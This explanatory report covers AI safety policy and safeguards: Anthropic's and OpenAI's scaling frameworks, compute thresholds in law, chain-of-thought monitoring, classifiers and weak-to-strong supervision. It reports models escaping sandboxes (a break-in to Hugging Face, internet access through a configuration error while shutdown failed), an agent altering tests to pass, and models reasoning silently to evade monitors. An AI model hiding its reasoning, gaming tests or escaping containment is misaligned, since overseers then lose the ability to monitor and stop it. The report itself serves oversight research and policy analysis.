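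A year later, METR examined whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on AECI, a combined benchmark score, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR estimated more broadly that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence for this.

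The assessment concerns the same danger as the staff survey but measures something different. Research could go twice as fast even if no model could replace a researcher, for example because each researcher gets much more done. The combined score also depends on having some benchmarks that the newest models have not saturated. Newsroom America describes the published assessment as heavily redacted, so other researchers will find it hard to check how METR reached its estimate.

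## Can safety rules be written before the models they govern?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules about when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first version in 2023 for models it had not yet built, and has revised it eight times since. Because of this policy, it mattered when Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. OpenAI has a similar policy, and the European Union and California have passed laws that cover future models. The methods for measuring models have aged worst in these rules, but some of the early guesses about which abilities would become dangerous have held up well.

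### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 19 September 2023, on biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a set of dangerous abilities with a set of safeguards. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that tested whether it could act and spread on its own. Anthropic would then need security that criminals were unlikely to get through. Before release, expert testers would have to try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

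Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to make stronger models got ahead of its safeguards. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic did not try to write rules for every future level, because it expected they "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Instead, it promised to define the ASL-4 tests "before we first train ASL-3 models", the ASL-5 tests before training ASL-4 models, and so on. This would keep the tests at least one level ahead of the models being trained.

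A model can also become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute is the amount of computation a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. If new methods make training four times as efficient, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning when a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could grow only fourfold before the next test, so it would still be below the dangerous level.

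### What Anthropic changed

Most of these specifics lasted between one and two and a half years.

| Commitment in 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Test at least every three months | Every six months from October 2024 |
| Keep a sixfold safety margin | Dropped in October 2024 |
| Treat success at half the autonomy tasks as ASL-3 | Success only prompts further testing from October 2024 |
| Define the ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Dropped in March 2025 |
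| Pause whenever safeguards are not ready | Limited to certain competitive situations from February 2026 |

Version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, kept the central promise, which Anthropic now described as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The changes mainly concerned measurement. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It also found that it had left basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, out of some tests.

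The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for each revision. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of improving the tests. Nobody could yet predict how large the safety margin should be. The best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, so Anthropic replaced the fixed list with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had also decided that the autonomy tasks set the bar for ASL-3 safeguards too low, because a model that could do them would not need those safeguards.

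Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 31 March 2025, dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The new version still partly kept to the idea of planning ahead by adding thresholds above ASL-3, including the ability to help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons. But Anthropic never fully worked out the safeguards for those higher levels.

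Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels", but ASL-3 security no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal one. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around the safeguards, which was more likely than theft to give many people an unguarded model.

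That argument is reasonable, but the timing was awkward. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month, after dropping one promise about ASL-3 and relaxing another in the two months or so before.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

Models had entered what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

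Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. In 2023 it had expected that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but when it is unclear whether a model has reached one, the evidence for acting is weak.

Finally, a single company might not be able to provide the safeguards that the higher levels required. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

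The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, the latest, Anthropic says it will promote the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans include a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

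Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to.

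The 2023 policy had an escape clause for competition, which allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly heading for a global catastrophe. The reason in 2026 was the more ordinary concern that careless companies would set the pace if careful ones stopped. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The remaining thresholds are still hard to apply. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress is running at twice its earlier rate, automated research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration is likely. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February, and wrote in July that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR estimates the recent speed-up at about 1.3 to 3 times, a range that extends both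 below and above the twofold threshold. METR may have used a different baseline from the policy's, but matching the baselines would not narrow the range.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if the rating was high or lower.

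A second version, in April 2025, kept only the two upper levels, High and Critical. A model at High needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needed them during development. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of areas and wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own commitments depend on what competitors did.

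On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Axios reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI had concluded that the framework, most of which still dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

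OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had written a threshold describing roughly this ability years before any model had it, and the threshold was clear enough to slow down an important product.

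The framework worked less well for another unreleased OpenAI model. During testing, that model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Rules that take effect when a developer judges a model dangerous can't help if that judgment comes too late.

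Rules written in advance also depend on who makes that judgment. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Why lawmakers used training compute

Lawmakers needed a trigger that relied less on a company's opinion of its own model. Both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it does not depend on the choice of scaffold or on how hard the testers try. Compute is expensive, so small companies and most university researchers fall below a high threshold. Models trained with more compute had also generally been more capable, although the EU law treats compute as only one approximation of ability.

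If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 30,000 would need about 96 days to perform 10²⁶ operations and a little under ten days to perform 10²⁵.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train such a model, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. The developer must notify the European Commission and can try to show that its model is an exception. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

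California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the improved version crosses the threshold. The heaviest duties fall on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

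### Models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of Kaplan's article, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it covers the main kinds of training that SB 53 counts.

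Anthropic did not list the models. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement does not rule out the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models and now thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10²⁶. Regulators would have trouble enforcing a threshold using outside estimates that far off, so they depend on the developers' records.

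Take a capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the Californian threshold.

| Rule | Does it cover this model? | Can it reach the developer in another way? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, because the model is above 10²⁵ | The Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, if the developer has trained another model above 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, if it is an Anthropic model, because the thresholds concern abilities | No |

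Under the EU law, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ if it is as capable as those above the threshold, based on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. This matters because Kaplan gave only an upper limit. A small Claude model could also be below 10²⁵, in which case the presumption would not apply to it.

SB 53 has no such test of ability. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic has done so for Mythos or Fable, it must publish a plan, and the law protects its employees when they report dangers. Anthropic already publishes a document to meet laws of this kind, so it evidently expects them to apply. But most of the duties concern frontier models, so the company could release the model in the example without the safety report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier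 model.

The gap would be wider for an efficient developer that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, because SB 53 would not apply to it at all, however capable its models were.

On the day Kaplan's article came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

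Lowering a training compute threshold helps only for a while. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today. Developers could reach it with 10²⁵ operations in about 25 months if training efficiency triples every year, or in about 15 months if it rises sixfold every year.

A measure that accounted for better methods would last longer. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly estimated effective compute from measures such as loss. Kaplan welcomes the proposal but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which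 models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could be very different as agents.

### Should companies be able to change the rules?

The case for fixed commitments is that a company writes them before it knows what it would give up by keeping them. Once a model is ready to sell, delay means losing customers to competitors, and the company can easily find reasons why a rule was too strict. Anthropic's experience supports this view. It credits its original policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

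Softer goals have been tested less. By April 2026 Anthropic had achieved two of the goals in its new roadmap, launching some research projects and finishing an internal report. Neither achievement shows whether the company would keep to a target that delayed an important model.

The case for revising safety rules is that the early ones contained mistakes. The autonomy tasks would have forced Anthropic to spend money on safeguards that it later considered unnecessary. Rigid schedules led to rushed tests, and more fixed rules would have caused more such problems. GovAI, an AI governance research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's account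 of itself.

These arguments apply to different parts of a policy. The evidence for changing the tests is good, because Anthropic had used them and could describe what went wrong. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of what competitors might do and what governments had failed to do, not because any experiment had shown that pausing was a mistake. Dropping it may still have been right, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But commercial pressure would also give a company reason to drop such a promise, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

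SB 53 deals with part of this problem. A large developer can change its published safety plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the plan in force. Anthropic keeps its plan for complying with such laws separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy would not automatically break the law. A company can also weaken its rules before they apply, as long as the new plan still covers the topics SB 53 lists.

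## Do safeguards still work when the model behind them gets stronger?

Anthropic and OpenAI have policies for when a model needs stronger safeguards, but a safeguard that worked on one model may not work on the next. Developers design and test safeguards with the models they have, and many rely on something those models can't do. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if the model writes its reasoning down, and a sealed test environment is safe only if the model can't get out. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 while it strengthened its containment. Other safeguards have improved, sometimes because developers could run them with stronger models.

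### Reading a model's reasoning

Most advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can have another model, the monitor, read it for signs of misbehavior. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it changes the test to let the broken program pass. The agent may report only that all the tests pass in its final message, but its chain of thought may describe how it changed the test.

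Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best if the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, much as most people need paper to multiply two five-digit numbers. The model also has to be bad at controlling what it writes, or it could leave out the incriminating parts.

In late 2025 both limits seemed to hold. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing. In some, the researchers changed the task, and the monitor had to work out from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken. In a third group, the monitor had to predict something about the result, such as whether the model had cheated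 on a coding task.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought nearly always worked much better than monitoring only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, though the researchers warned that much larger runs might. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that further training after pretraining made them worse at it.

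By November the outlook had changed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. The study examined how pretraining, network design, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text affect how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they control what their chain of thought contains. Better pretraining and some changes in network design improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated text could improve control, although in March further training had seemed to reduce it.

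They measured pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model's average loss is L, its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss from 2.08 to 1.95 lowers the perplexity from about 8 to about 7.

Pachocki, who helped lead the study, has proposed limits on pretraining loss. The study gives another reason for these limits, because they would slow one source of growth in silent reasoning. Developers could still increase silent reasoning by changing the network's design.

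draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence that lower perplexity goes with more silent reasoning. The post asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the time horizon without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. That figure would help show how much a monitor might miss. If a model can manage only three-minute tasks silently, it would probably have to write out much of a harmful plan that would take a person an hour. If its silent time horizon reached an hour, it might not.

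OpenAI calls both measures imperfect because a model that can reason silently may still write down its plans. The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives more direct evidence. In OpenAI's standard evaluations, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found in pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

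*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring a model by reading its reasoning will very likely no longer be able to do its current job, and argues that OpenAI has no promising backup. That may understate what OpenAI already does. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a monitoring system that starts with detectors of the model's internal activity. Later stages still read the model's reasoning when it is available, so the detectors don't fully replace that kind of monitoring.

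Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

Here C is the chain of thought, O is the output, H(O) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and H(O | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The method does not use a monitor's verdict as a reward, because doing so could teach a model to satisfy the monitor. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose chains of thought had become less informative. Those models were built to have this problem, so the result may not carry over to a leading model that has gradually become better at silent reasoning.

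A developer can also use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, this could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor. OpenAI called the tradeoff a "monitorability tax". A company could accept it for work a smaller model can do, but not for work that only its strongest model can do.

### Approving each step

Many agents ask a person for permission before they change a file or run a command. This safeguard works only if the agent makes few enough requests for the person to read and understand each one. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each of 300 approvals needs 100 minutes, and someone supervising five such agents needs more than eight hours. That person will probably either slow the agents down or stop reading carefully.

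Even with enough time, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether an action is safe. Twenty commands can each look harmless but cause harm together. The problem gets worse when the model knows more about the work than its reviewer does.

In OpenAI's monitoring of its own research, people review only the cases that look most serious. If the automatic stages find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff. If the staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

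This rule lets staff stop the model without first understanding everything it did. But they never get to judge problems that the automatic checks miss. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computation used to run the monitored models.

### Sending dangerous questions to an older model

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that automatically check for dangerous requests, and with a fallback to an older model. Fable 5.2 works similarly, usually falling back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

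Falling back to another model is less disruptive than refusing. A student who asks how a famous computer virus spread still gets an answer, and it may be just as good. The switch is a bigger problem for a security engineer who needs help with a difficult flaw, because the engineer wanted the newer model for this kind of work. In a long job, the engineer may also get some answers from one model and some from another.

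Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent users, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million cybersecurity questions are dangerous. The table compares two possible settings.

| Setting | Dangerous questions caught | Dangerous questions missed | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 95 | 5 | 19,998 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 99 | 1 | 99,990 |

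At the looser setting, more than 99% of the flagged questions are harmless. The stricter setting catches four additional dangerous questions but also sends about 80,000 additional harmless ones to the older model. A developer may still choose it if one missed question could lead to a serious attack.

A classifier can become less adequate as the model gets more capable, even if its error rate stays the same. Five missed questions may matter little if the model gives vague advice, but a great deal if it can find and exploit new flaws. The developer also has to know which subjects to look for, because a classifier trained to recognise questions about weapons and hacking may miss a kind of misuse that only the latest model makes possible.

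The fallback is safe only if the older model is weak enough in the flagged subject. Anthropic uses different fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, which suggests that it judges this separately for each subject. If it later replaces Opus 4.8 with a stronger fallback, it will have to make that judgment again.

By at least one measure, safeguards against misuse have become harder to break. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

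Greater ability may have helped the newer models recognise misuse, but the comparison does not show that it did. Developers were also working on the safeguards, and protection varied between companies.

### OpenAI's pauses

Developers train and test agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate an agent from other systems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, an OpenAI model's break-in to Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 showed that this isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

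OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let them resume one by one under tighter controls. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The new controls were meant to prevent a single security failure from letting a model onto the internet, but OpenAI was still putting them in place.

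On 20 September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient.

The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) gives the same length of time.

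The pause lasted until 1 October. On 28 September, before it ended, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but their engineers work with systems they understand better.

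In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access, behind several barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company uses its strongest models to attack those barriers to look for weaknesses. Monitors track everything its frontier research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.

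OpenAI also has a central system, Control Room, for stopping models. It is connected to every research job that runs a model and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. If the system itself goes down, the models' output stops. In September, by contrast, the shutdown system failed and the model carried on.

The 35 seconds do not include detection time. If monitors again took 15 minutes to notice a problem and the automatic pause worked, the model would be online for a little under 16 minutes. That would be a large improvement, but detection would account for most of the remaining delay. An agent that acts every five seconds could take about 180 actions in 15 minutes.

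Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then give it access to the internet and company systems. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts triggered during employee use. Outside testers also examine its most capable models. OpenAI says it has held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

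It is harder to say how much the models' growing ability contributed to the September failure. A model found and used a gap that OpenAI's staff had left open, but a weaker model might have found it too. The July break-in is stronger evidence that a model had become too capable for its containment, since OpenAI itself drew that conclusion. Both incidents show that a developer can't rely on one barrier being set up correctly.

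The new controls also do not have a long record yet. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. It also reports that California sued the company in November, alleging that its agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

### Using stronger models as guards

OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. It hopes monitoring, alignment training and security will then improve as fast as the models they protect against.

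There is some evidence that safeguards improve when the model behind them gets stronger. In 2025 experiments, OpenAI had many models monitor GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable models generally made better monitors, and reasoning models improved when allowed to reason for longer. A developer can therefore improve an existing safeguard by replacing its monitor with a newer model or by using more computation on the same one.

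In a test with o4-mini, extra reasoning by the monitor helped more when the monitor could read o4-mini's chain of thought than when it could see only actions and answers. So the expected decline in monitorability could also reduce the benefit of a better monitor.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, one of which is that the monitor catches harm. A more capable monitor may be more likely to catch harm, but it can't read reasoning that the monitored model never wrote down.

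A monitor can sometimes get more information by asking follow-up questions. OpenAI's researchers questioned models after they had finished, asking, for example, whether they had done anything "sketchy". This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit came from the chain of thought the models produced while answering, and the answers alone revealed less. The results were preliminary, but the method requires extra computation only when a developer wants to look more closely.

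Using models as guards also creates a timing problem. A developer can test its sandbox with its strongest current model, but the next model may find a weakness that the current one missed. The developer needs the sandbox during the next model's training, before it can use that model as a guard.

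## How can a safety method be tested before its model exists?

The main way to test a safeguard before its model exists is to recreate the problem with today's models. For example, people may one day have to supervise models that know far more than they do, so researchers have a small, weak model supervise a larger, stronger one. They can measure how well the supervision worked because people can still check the stronger model's answers.

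### A weak model teaches a strong one

OpenAI researchers introduced this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Developers commonly train chatbots by having people rate a model's replies and reinforcing the highly rated ones. This works only if the raters can tell good replies from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, raters may not know whether it is safe to run.

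The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small model on questions with correct answers. It becomes the weak supervisor and answers a new set of questions, making some mistakes.
2. They train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes.
3. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

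They then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 78% and the strong ceiling 90%. The PGR is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6, so weak supervision recovered 60% of the gap. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had learned from correct answers, 0 means it matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse than its supervisor.

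A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0. A student can do better because it learned a lot in pretraining. A large model may be able to tell good code from bad, for example, and need the supervisor's answers only to learn that this is the task. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical version of this, in which the supervisor's imperfect labels pass on a specialised skill and the student combines it with harder, more general skills from pretraining. Too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the general skills.

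Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The table gives the results of simply training the student on the supervisor's answers.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises |
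| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap is small | Recovery falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. But the results were weakest for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings alone will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

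They also tried to improve the results. One method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another, called bootstrapping, used a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. It helped with chess, made little difference to the language questions and did not improve preference prediction. No method worked on every task. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried several methods in the same set-up, and only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

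### Why the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues gave several reasons why their results might be too optimistic. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from so much human writing. Such a model might therefore learn to give the answers its human supervisors would give, including their mistakes. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did.

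The students had also probably seen people answer similar questions during pretraining, which would make their knowledge easier to bring out. Nobody has written down answers beyond human ability, so a future model would have to work them out some other way, and weak supervision might not bring out that knowledge. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, supervise a newer one that had learned from pictures without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. But people are good at recognising objects in pictures, so this result is only weak evidence about abilities that people lack.

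Future models may also learn in ways that today's models do not. One proposed check was to have eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models and see whether the results look similar. This would at least replace the weak model's mistakes with human ones.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when they and their supervisors initially made different mistakes. Some of the benefit came from information that the supervisor had and the student lacked. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong-ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, so the ceiling is not a true upper limit.

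They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, future models will have less to learn from one another. It is unclear what this means for human supervisors, whose mistakes may be quite different.

### What later tests found

Supervisors will often have to judge work unlike anything they learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this by training a weak supervisor on one kind of data, then training a student on the supervisor's answers to a different kind. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

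*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied related methods for getting correct answers out of a model without correct labels for the task. Some use no labels at all, while others train the model on easy questions in the hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. Earlier tests had used unusually tidy data, so the paper added three complications.

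Some of the test data had a misleading feature that was easier for the model to detect than the truth. In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and the text said that someone agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the methods were meant to sort political statements by truth, but nearly all sorted them mainly by political leaning.

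In another test, at most 1% of the computer commands in the training data were malicious. Only one method was good at telling them from safe commands, and only with the larger of two models. The last test mixed mathematics with questions of political opinion, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

No method handled any of the three complications reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training itself, which uses similar ideas about confidence, but their results show how much a good score can depend on convenient data.

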